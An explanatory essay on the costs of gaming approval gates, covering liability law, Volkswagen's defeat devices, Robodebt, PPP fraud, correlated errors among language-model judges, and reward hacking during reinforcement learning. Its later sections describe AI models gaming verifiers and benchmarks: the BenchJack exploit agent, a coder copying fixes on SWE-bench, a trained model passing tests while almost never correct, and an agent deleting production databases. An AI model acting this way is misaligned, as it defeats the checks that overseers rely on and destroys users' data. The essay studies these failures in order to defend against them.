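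Suppose the patch company could buy a second set of tests for $700,000 a month that would stop 20 of the 50 false accepts. The tests would save the company $520,000, made up of $400,000 of its own losses and $120,000 of expected liability, so it doesn't buy them. But they would also prevent $600,000 of losses to customers. In total, the tests would prevent $1,000,000 of harm for $700,000, so going without them is negligent by Hand's test.

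Suppose courts apply the legal test reliably, so that a careful company pays customers nothing and a careless one pays for every loss that customers trace to it. Going without the tests then costs the company $600,000 a month in expected liability (50 × 0.4 × $30,000). Buying them removes that liability and saves $400,000 of the company's own losses, so they become worth the price.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually hear about what a reasonable person would have done. Gaming still matters, because an operator that pays for approvals can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee people shaping their work to pass.

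### Damages when few cases come to light

In the first example, the company pays for only one-fifth of the harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should correct for this by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. Damages of $30,000 / 0.2, or $150,000, would raise the company's expected liability to $30,000. If gaming hid the faults better and halved the chance of discovery, the right figure would be $300,000. By the same reasoning, an accident that nobody could hide needs no extra damages.

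A court sees only the case in front of it and has to guess how many others escaped liability. US constitutional law also limits how far the court can raise damages to account for those cases. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. Of the $300,000 in damages, $270,000 would be punitive, which is nine times the $30,000 in compensation and at the top of the single-digit range.

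Larger awards don't help if the company can't pay them. Shavell (1986) called this the "judgment proof problem" and showed that firms with too few assets take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million loss to customers from 2% to 1%. It prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a company with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million. If it is liable regardless of fault, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $50,000 a year, so it won't buy it.

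Under strict liability, the company would need $20 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under a negligence rule it would need only $10 million, because a careful company isn't liable at all and so avoids the full 2% risk. Shavell proved that, for this reason, negligence rules generally still motivate companies to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. With $5 million, the patch company would skip the precaution under either rule.

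Submitters often have even less money. A contributor who received $100 for a gamed patch is unlikely to have $50,000, so customers will sue the company, which will rarely recover much from the contributor.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Volkswagen's diesel scandal is a rare case in which both researchers have estimated the public harm and the company has published its costs. The gate was the standard US emissions test, which puts a car through a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognize the test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

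In May 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, published road tests that exposed the difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the violation on September 18, 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and the US cases eventually covered about 590,000.

Volkswagen badly underestimated what gaming emissions tests would cost. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the people who prepared its 2014 accounts thought they could resolve the matter at comparatively little expense. *Key events*, from Volkswagen's 2023 report, adds that a US law firm had advised that regulators had settled similar cases amicably in the past. This is the company's own account, and it has had to defend itself against investors' lawsuits. But the mistake it describes is easy to make when estimates rely mainly on past settlements.

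Days after the EPA's announcement, Volkswagen set aside €6.5 billion. By March 2020 it put its total costs at €31.3 billion, nearly five times as much. New costs have since dwindled. The company recorded another €0.1 billion for 2025 and no longer reports the scandal as a special item.

Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated that the excess pollution from 482,000 US cars through 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, with a plausible range of 10 to 150, at a social cost of $450 million. Chossière and colleagues (2017) studied 2.6 million cars sold in Germany and estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe, at a cost of €1.9 billion. If the other 8 million or so affected cars worldwide each did as much harm as the German ones, the total would be about €8 billion.

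That extrapolation is crude, and it leaves out pollution after 2015 and most harm short of death. Alexander and Schwandt (2022) found that a 10% rise in car exhaust caused by the cheating cars raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and acute asthma attacks in children by 8%. Still, Volkswagen probably paid far more than the estimated cost of the early deaths. Much of the money compensated owners for a separate loss, since they had paid for clean cars that weren't clean. If the whole €31.3 billion had been damages for €8 billion of harm, it would have been the right amount under Polinsky and Shavell's formula for a company with about a one-in-four chance of having to pay.

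The penalties also weren't proportional to the harm in each country. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each US car. In 2018 German prosecutors imposed a €1 billion fine that covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 each. Yet the estimated deaths per car are almost four times higher in the German study than in the US one, so a company that estimated its liability from the harm alone would have been wrong in both countries.

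The EPA approved Volkswagen's cars but bore none of the resulting costs. The main US settlement, worth up to $14.7 billion, paid car owners and funded cleaner transport but set aside nothing for people made ill by the exhaust.

### Treble damages and weak checks

When the operator is the US government, it has a strong legal remedy against submitters who deceive it. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim, which the Justice Department set in 2025 at between $14,308 and $28,619. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not honest mistakes.

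Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, tripling the loss is the right correction if one false claim in three leads to the claimant paying damages. The False Claims Act also raises that chance by letting whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

For an automated gate that handles many small claims, the False Claims Act's per-claim penalties matter more than its triple damages. If a clinic knowingly bills for 1,000 needless scans at $300 each, triple damages are $900,000, but the penalties are at least $14.3 million. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a US appeals court upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million over 214 false claims that had cost the government $755.54.

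A weak check doesn't excuse a submitter who lied to pass it, but an operator can damage its own case. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. Paying a claim while actually knowing that the claimant broke a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that finds an exploit and keeps paying may therefore lose its right to triple damages.

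Private operators have to rely mainly on contracts and ordinary fraud law. In the US, a victim of fraud generally has no duty to investigate what it was told, but it can't ignore an obvious falsehood. Fraud also requires a false statement, and a contributor whose patch recognizes the tests may not have made one, since they only submitted code that passed. The patch company would have a better claim if its terms required contributors to confirm that their patches fix the problem generally and don't detect the tests.

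### Software under the new EU rules

Consumers harmed by a bad patch may not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and defines software, including cloud services and AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

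Several of its rules bear directly on a company that approves patches:

- A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale. It can't do so if the defect came from a software update under its control. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial update may also bring an older product under the new rules.
- Someone else's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A Product* (2026) applies this to a hacker who exploits a weakness, and it would seem to cover a contributor who games the tests too.
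- Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for it.
- Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A company that sells automated gates could face that question when its product approves something dangerous.

Passing the gate is a poor defense against liability. The manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A defect that the company's tests missed but another test would have found doesn't meet that standard.

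Claimants can also ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, which could include its audit results. The company would gain little by auditing less to avoid this, because it can also be required to compile new documents from what it already holds. If it fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

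But the directive covers much less than the total harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy are excluded. If the patch company's customers are businesses, almost none of their $30,000 would qualify, and they would have to rely on their contracts. The directive also provides only compensation, with no multiplier for undiscovered cases. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

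Member states had until December 9 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on October 27. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence from suppliers and other third parties too. Ireland's responsible ministry had promised to meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft as of December 4.

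Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until national law puts it into effect, so victims in countries that are late to do this may have to use the old rules. The national versions also differ. Finland and Sweden, for example, don't require a claimant's difficulty in proving a defect to be "excessive" before a court presumes one, which makes claims easier.

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have filled some of the remaining gaps (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Other claims over AI errors therefore depend mostly on national law. The new directive does not bind the UK, but the UK's Law Commission is consulting until January 14, 2027, on a proposal to treat software as a product.

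### What insurers will pay for

Insurance can cover some of this liability, but insurers are becoming more selective about AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US policies, published new exclusions for general liability insurance. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies covering directors and professional errors.

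Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes the insurer Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Under that wording, the patch company could lose cover for a faulty patch because a contributor wrote it with an AI agent, even if the company used no AI itself.

These exclusions are optional, and Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) points out that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had filed. The practical danger is that a company may not notice when its cover changes at renewal.

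Many cyber insurers now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). The payouts can be small, though, and a $5 million policy might pay $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS using valid credentials, so there was no break-in for a policy to cover. Losses from a gamed patch that the gate approved could go uncovered for the same reason.

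Large, correlated losses are the hardest to insure. National Law Review's *Client Alert* notes that an AI system can repeat one mistake across a whole customer base before anyone notices, and some insurers exclude such events. If one trick let 500 patches through in a month and the patch company had to pay for all the customer losses, it would owe $15 million. A policy with a $500,000 limit would cover about 3% of that. Bigger policies exist, but none as large as the biggest AI developers want. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI errors up to $50 million, and that cover in the billions isn't available.

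### Robodebt and liability for wrongful rejections

An operator can make its gate stricter, but wrongful rejections can create liability too. Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to catch wrongful approvals by automatically searching for welfare recipients who had underreported their income. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and properly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even those without work. The government then demanded repayment and usually left the person to prove that they owed nothing.

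The scheme ran from 2016 until 2019, when a court ruled it illegal. A government inquiry later called it "neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the government's repayment and compensation costs at A$2.4 billion, which appears to include demands the government dropped as well as money it paid. In 2021, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million.

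The first settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. Legal and administrative costs could bring the total for this second settlement to A$548 million. Refunds, compensation and these costs come to about A$1.4 billion, nearly twice what the scheme had collected.

An operator can get into this position by applying the threshold rule. Suppose a benefits office loses $2,000 on each wrongful payment and counts only $50 of staff time for each wrongful demand. Under the rule, it would accept a claim only if the claim is at least 97.6% likely to be sound, so it would demand money from people who are 97% likely to owe nothing. If each wrongful demand instead leads to $2,000 of refunds, compensation and legal costs, the threshold falls to 50%.

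People usually notice a false demand for money, but each debt is too small to justify a lawsuit, which protects the operator. A class action removes that protection by combining the claims, as one did for about 400,000 people in Australia.

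## One exploit, many approvals

As in the first example, one reusable exploit can concentrate the patch company's false accepts in a few very expensive months without changing the average of 50 a month. If each of the 1,000 unsound patches has its own independent 5% chance of passing, the standard deviation is about 7. Suppose instead that each month there is a 5% chance that a single exploit passes all 1,000. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is about 218. On average, 19 months in 20 have no false accepts, and the other has 1,000, which cost $20 million.

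Most gates fall between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the verdicts on any two unsound patches, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With n patches and a false-accept rate of a, the variance of the count is the sum of n variances of a(1 − a) and n(n − 1) covariances of ra(1 − a), so

variance = na(1 − a) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The bracket shows how much correlation multiplies the variance.

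| Correlation r | Variance multiplier | Standard deviation of monthly false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 69 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 218 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by comparing a few patches, but across 1,000 patches it more than triples the standard deviation, because they form almost half a million pairs.

Correlation also makes the average harder to estimate. In the all-or-nothing case, there is a 54% chance that a full year passes without the exploit, and the company would conclude that its gate never approves an unsound patch. Auditing more patches in each of those months wouldn't help. The company would need more months of records, or someone to try to break the gate on purpose.

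### When the spread matters

As with the threshold rule, losses that arrive together matter if the company can't absorb a bad month. In the all-or-nothing case, a company with $5 million in the bank has an 84% chance of at least one month in three years with losses large enough to bankrupt it.

Finding many faulty patches at once can also exceed repair capacity. Suppose engineers can repair 100 faulty patches a month, and each patch does $2,000 of damage for every month it waits. If 50 are found each month, engineers repair them all within the month, and the delay costs $2 million over 20 months. If all 1,000 are found at once, the last ones wait ten months and the delay costs $11 million. A single repair that fixes every copy would avoid this queue.

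Finally, losses can rise faster than the number of false accepts. Customers may tolerate a few faults but cancel their contracts after many. If each false accept costs $40,000 instead of $20,000 in any month with more than 200 of them, the average monthly cost stays at $1 million in the independent case and doubles to $2 million in the all-or-nothing case.

### Why the average rises too

A working exploit attracts more unsound patches, but the estimate so far assumes that the same 1,000 arrive whether or not an exploit exists. At a 5% false-accept rate, the $3 submission fee made throwaway patches unprofitable. Once an exploit passes every time, each patch earns its contributor a $95 profit, so the fee no longer deters anyone.

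Other contributors will copy a trick like that. In the earlier example of an open exploit, use stayed at 50 patches a month, so a 10% monthly chance of discovery meant 500 patches on average. If use instead starts at 50 and grows at a monthly rate g, and the chance of discovery is h, the average is

50 / (1 − (1 + g)(1 − h)).

Growth of 5% a month raises the average to about 900 patches, and growth of 10% raises it to 5,000. Above about 11%, the formula gives no finite average, and only the number of patches people can send limits the total.

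The number of submissions one exploit can get approved depends on the weakness behind it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, measured this for AI benchmarks, which are gates in the sense that they pass or fail a model's work. Their paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark assigns scores, look for weaknesses and build an exploit. The exploit could use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

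According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, the team's first exploits scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, and about 98% and 73% on the other two, without solving a single task. The paper extends the work to ten benchmarks and reports near-perfect scores on nine.

Wang and colleagues found 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Thirty flaws that each affect one task could compromise fewer tasks than a single flaw in how a benchmark separates the model from the scoring.

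These scores show what a determined search can find, not how often models cheat in ordinary use. But Wang and colleagues also cite an unstaged case in which the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench by copying fixes from the projects' histories, so one trick worked on many unrelated tasks.

### Suspicious pandemic loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program offers evidence of copying on a much larger scale. Between April 2020 and May 2021, it lent businesses about $780 billion through roughly 4,900 lenders. Businesses needed the money urgently, and Banking Dive notes that the program had no robust verification requirements. The share of loans made by FinTech lenders, which rely on apps and screening software instead of established customer relationships, rose from under 10% in the first round to over 70% by April 2021.

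Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched more than ten million of these loans for four main warning signs:

- The borrower claimed to be a company but didn't appear properly in state business registers.
- Several businesses at one residential address received loans.
- The loan implied unusually high pay per employee for the industry and area.
- The number of jobs didn't match the borrower's application to another relief program.

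They then checked these against other signs, such as round loan amounts and criminal records. In one check, they compared the number of loans with the Census Bureau's count of businesses in each industry and county. About 36% of FinTech loans to first-time business borrowers were in excess of that count, compared with 13% for traditional lenders.

In another check, closer to a test for copying, Griffin and colleagues looked for groups of loans from the same lender in the same county with matching amounts, numbers of jobs and industries, expecting local networks to reuse what had worked. The more a lender's loans in a county clustered this way, the more of them had the main warning signs.

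The share of FinTech loans with warning signs also rose, from about 10% early in the PPP to more than 40% by the end, according to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*. In the journal version (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023), suspicious FinTech lending in 2021 is four times its initial level. A follow-up paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024), found that suspicious loans spread over time between areas with strong social ties, and that these areas often used the same lenders. Copying would produce this pattern, but areas with strong ties may also resemble each other in ways that encourage fraud.

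The totals are disputed. The 2021 draft reported 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion, about 17% of the loans and 10% of the money. According to FA Magazine's *Fintechs Found To Be Much More Likely To OK Suspicious PPP Loans*, one large lender, Capital Plus, replied that the study included loans it had never made, and said it had declined more than 20% of the loans that the government's website listed as approved or funded. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* describes how lenders attacked the data and methods and pressed the researchers' university to stop the release. The draft discloses that Griffin owns firms that investigate financial fraud, so he has an interest too.

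The $76 billion could be higher or lower than the actual amount of fraud. Two honest freelancers in the same apartment building could trigger the address warning, while a fraudster with a registered shell company and plausible wages might trigger nothing. Prosecutions are little help in estimating the total, because the Justice Department's press releases covered only 355 loans at the time of the draft. The differences between lenders are more convincing. Nine of the ten lenders with the highest rates of suspicious loans were FinTechs, but Square and Intuit, also FinTechs, had some of the lowest, so an online process didn't have to let so many of these loans through.

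### Why a second gate may not help

An obvious defense is to add another gate and approve only what passes both. If each gate misses 5% of unsound patches and the misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the gates share a blind spot, both can miss the same 5%. With a correlation of r between the misses, the joint rate is

0.0025 + 0.0475r.

At a correlation of 0.4, about 2.2% of bad patches pass both gates, nearly nine times the figure for independent gates. The patch company would have about 21 false accepts a month instead of 2.5. The second gate also rejects sound patches. If it rejects 5% of them independently of the first gate, it adds about 430 false rejects a month at a cost of $86,000, and in the worst case it prevents no false accepts.

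Gaming pushes a pair of gates toward the worst case, because submitters search for whatever passes both. At a joint rate of 0.25%, a contributor who tries unrelated throwaway patches needs 400 attempts on average, which cost $800. If the patch that passes uses a reusable trick, the contributor is in profit by the ninth approval. Once the contributor starts reusing the trick, the 0.25% rate no longer applies to their submissions.

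Independence is doubtful even when nobody is gaming. For critical software, engineers had proposed running several versions of a program and taking the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defense system. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

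Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees.

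About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested one possible explanation, that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. This would also apply to patches that have passed a first gate. They cautioned that the result covers one small application, and that several versions may still be more reliable than one, though less so than if they failed independently. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

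### Shared errors among language models

Many operators now use language models as gates, and even models from different companies may not err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator that upgrades both gates to more accurate models may therefore reduce each one's errors while making the remaining errors overlap more.

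Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the variance multiplier gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

However many such judges an operator adds, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the accuracy gap between the actual panel and an independent one, but the main analysis sorted items into just three levels of difficulty.

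Voting can even be worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote couldn't identify which. (Training that rewards the majority's answer has the same problem.)

Different evidence helps more than another opinion. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, asked three small models to judge factual claims, some of which had a number or a name changed to make them false. Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, the three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a changed number and 3.1% of those with a changed name. These rates are 3 and 18 times what they would be if the models erred independently. Changed names had the higher ratio but the lower rate of unanimous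 acceptance, so an operator should look at the joint rate as well as the ratio.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim, the joint rate fell to zero in both groups. This was an easy test because the changed claims directly contradicted their references. But on claims that contradicted themselves, the models' majority vote accepted 13.8% of the false ones with references, compared with 1.3% without them. For the patch company, a second gate that runs the program on real customer data is likely to help more than a second model that reads the same code.

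### Copies are easier to find

Copying makes an exploit more likely to turn up in a random audit, which helps the operator. If one exploit accounts for 10% of approvals, a random audit of 29 approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one copy, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%.

| Exploit's share of approvals | Random audits for a 95% chance of including a copy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
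| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Auditors who miss half of the copies need about twice as many audits.

When many patches use the same trick, finding one can expose the rest. In a month when 500 such patches pass, an audit of 53 approvals has a 95% chance of catching at least one, and the company can then search its records for the others. If 500 contributors had each found a different trick, the same audit would catch about three of the patches on average and leave 497 in place, at a cost of $9.9 million.

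Audits also limit how far an exploit can spread. Suppose contributors use a new trick once in its first month, and its use doubles every month after that. If the company audits 300 of its 8,600 approvals each month, the chance of discovery rises as the trick spreads, from 3% in the first month to about two-thirds in the sixth. The company then stops the trick after an average of about 41 patches, or 82 if auditors recognize only half of the patches that use it. If the chance of discovery instead stayed at 10% a month, the average number of patches would have no limit.

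Tailored exploits don't have this weakness, because a contributor who devises a new trick for every patch leaves auditors no repeated pattern to search for. The extra work is hard to justify for a $100 payment, but it can be worthwhile for a thief who wants access to the payment system. The company should therefore expect random audits to find low-effort, widely copied exploits, and should inspect its most valuable items individually.

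A gate can remain exploitable after its known exploits are fixed. When the Berkeley team had a coding agent repair each benchmark, nearly all of the original exploits stopped working. But when the team ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already kept the model well separated from the scoring. After up to three rounds of repairs, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack found no further exploits on two of them. In benchmarks where the model could interfere with its own scoring, new exploits soon replaced the old ones. If a patch can alter the tests used to judge it, the company should move those tests out of the patch's reach before spending more on blocking individual exploits.

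## Rewarding gamed outputs during reinforcement learning

A human contributor whose gamed patch is approved may choose to submit more like it. When a model in training submits the patch, the approval itself makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a developer gives a language model tasks such as math problems or bugs to fix, and the model generates several attempts at each. A verifier, the gate used in training, gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If one of four attempts passes, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. If the passing attempt is gamed, the update makes the trick more likely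 and the other three attempts less likely, even if one of them was nearly right.

Usually nobody uses the outputs a model produces during training, so a false accept does no direct damage. It costs money by changing the model, which changes the rate of later errors.

### A worked example

Suppose the patch company trains its own coding model and uses its current tests as the verifier. Before training, 40% of the model's patches are sound, 3% are gamed and pass, and 57% are unsound and fail. The tests therefore pass 3 of every 60 patches that aren't sound, which is the company's usual false-accept rate of 5%. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the tests never reject a sound patch.

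Suppose also that, relative to failing patches, each round of training makes sound patches 1.5 times as common and gamed patches twice as common. The gamed patches multiply faster because they all use one trick, which is easier to learn than fixing many different bugs.

| Round | Patches that pass | Sound patches | Hacked share of approvals | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 40% | 7% | 5% |
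| 4 | 81% | 66% | 19% | 46% |
| 8 | 97% | 55% | 43% | 93% |
| 12 | 99.7% | 30% | 70% | 99.5% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 12% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The false-accept rate rises from 5% to 99.5% in 12 rounds, even though the company hasn't changed any tests. The share of sound patches peaks at about two-thirds in round 5 and then falls, while the pass rate keeps rising. If the company saved a copy of the model after each round and released the one with the highest pass rate, it would release the worst one.

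### When the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues analyze this feedback mathematically. They call the fraction of outputs that the verifier accepts p, and the hacked share of those accepted outputs q. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so correct outputs make up p(1 − q) of the total. Training always raises p in their model, but it can raise q too. Correctness falls at any moment when

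p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted outputs are gamed, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs. Between rounds 4 and 8 of the example, the shift toward gamed patches removes about 23 percentage points of sound patches, while the higher pass rate adds about 12.

Moya and colleagues then ask what makes q grow. Each training update moves the model's parameters in some direction. Correct, hacked and rejected outputs each have their own direction, the one that makes that group more likely. The hacked share grows if and only if

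leakage + qD > 0,

where D measures how far apart the correct and hacked directions are.

The term qD is the *hack bias*, and it is never negative. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so the more often a model already hacks, the more strongly each update pushes it toward hacking.

The other term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive if the changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct outputs. For example, learning to read the test files may help a model write correct patches, but help it even more to write patches that pass those tests without being correct. Leakage is negative if the model learns something that helps it write correct patches more than hacks, such as how the program stores its data.

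Negative leakage can create a tipping point. If D is 1 and leakage is −0.2, the hacked share shrinks below 20% and grows above it. D and leakage both change during training, so the tipping point moves.

In simulations with simple models, the effect of training on correctness depended on the initial share of hacks among accepted outputs. At 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell. At 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded period, although reward kept rising.

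### Why training logs can't reveal the errors

The patch company can't detect the problem from its training logs, however detailed they are. Moya and colleagues prove this by imagining the same model and verifier in two possible worlds, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the model gets the same rewards and the logs follow the same pattern. An alarm based on the logs is therefore just as likely to go off when there are no hacks as when there are many.

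It is possible to know that some accepted outputs are hacks without knowing which ones. For any accepted output, any method of labeling it from the logs would be wrong at least half the time in some scenario consistent with the verdicts.

The logs also aren't enough to guarantee that a correction is safe. The same verdicts can fit two scenarios in which the correct outputs and the hacks are swapped, so an adjustment that suppresses hacks in one suppresses correct outputs in the other. The common safeguard of penalizing a model for moving too far from its starting point has the same problem.

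These results rule out guarantees but still allow good guesses. An engineer who sees that a patch edits the test file can tell that it is a hack because they know what a patch should do, which is information the verdicts don't contain.

### Correcting the model with audits

Audits can supply the missing information. The obvious correction, training the model to make the audited hacks less likely, can also suppress correct outputs because the same parameters produce both. This happened at first in one of the simulations.

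Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate rises. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacked, so with that rate of increase unchanged, any slowdown in the growth of hacked outputs speeds up the growth of correct ones by the same amount.

The experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace digits in a sequence according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected examples.

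| Training method | Correct outputs on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |
| Verifier, with audits of all accepted outputs | 97.2% |

With the verifier alone, the model passed 99.4% of the time while almost never being right.

This is strong evidence that audits can reverse hacking, but the conditions were favorable because the audits were always right and the hack was a single known shortcut. An auditor of real patches would miss some hacks. Auditing a quarter of all accepted outputs would also be expensive for a company whose developers have to check each one by hand. The proof holds only if the audits cover every hack the model produces, though the experiment suggests that partial coverage can be enough.

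### Does training tolerate a faulty verifier?

Published studies seem to conflict on how much damage verifier errors do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 of them and attributed most of the conflict to differences in the kind of error studied. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors the model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy what it has learned.

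*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory for random errors. It uses

J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

If J is positive, correct outputs still earn more reward on average than incorrect ones, so training improves the model, but more slowly. If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information. If J is negative, training makes the model worse. Both error rates at the patch company's gate are 5%, so J is 0.9, which would hardly slow training if the errors were random.

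Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random grading errors affect training on simple Python problems. They reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B, reversal rates of up to 20% left the average score within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30% the loss was two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially.

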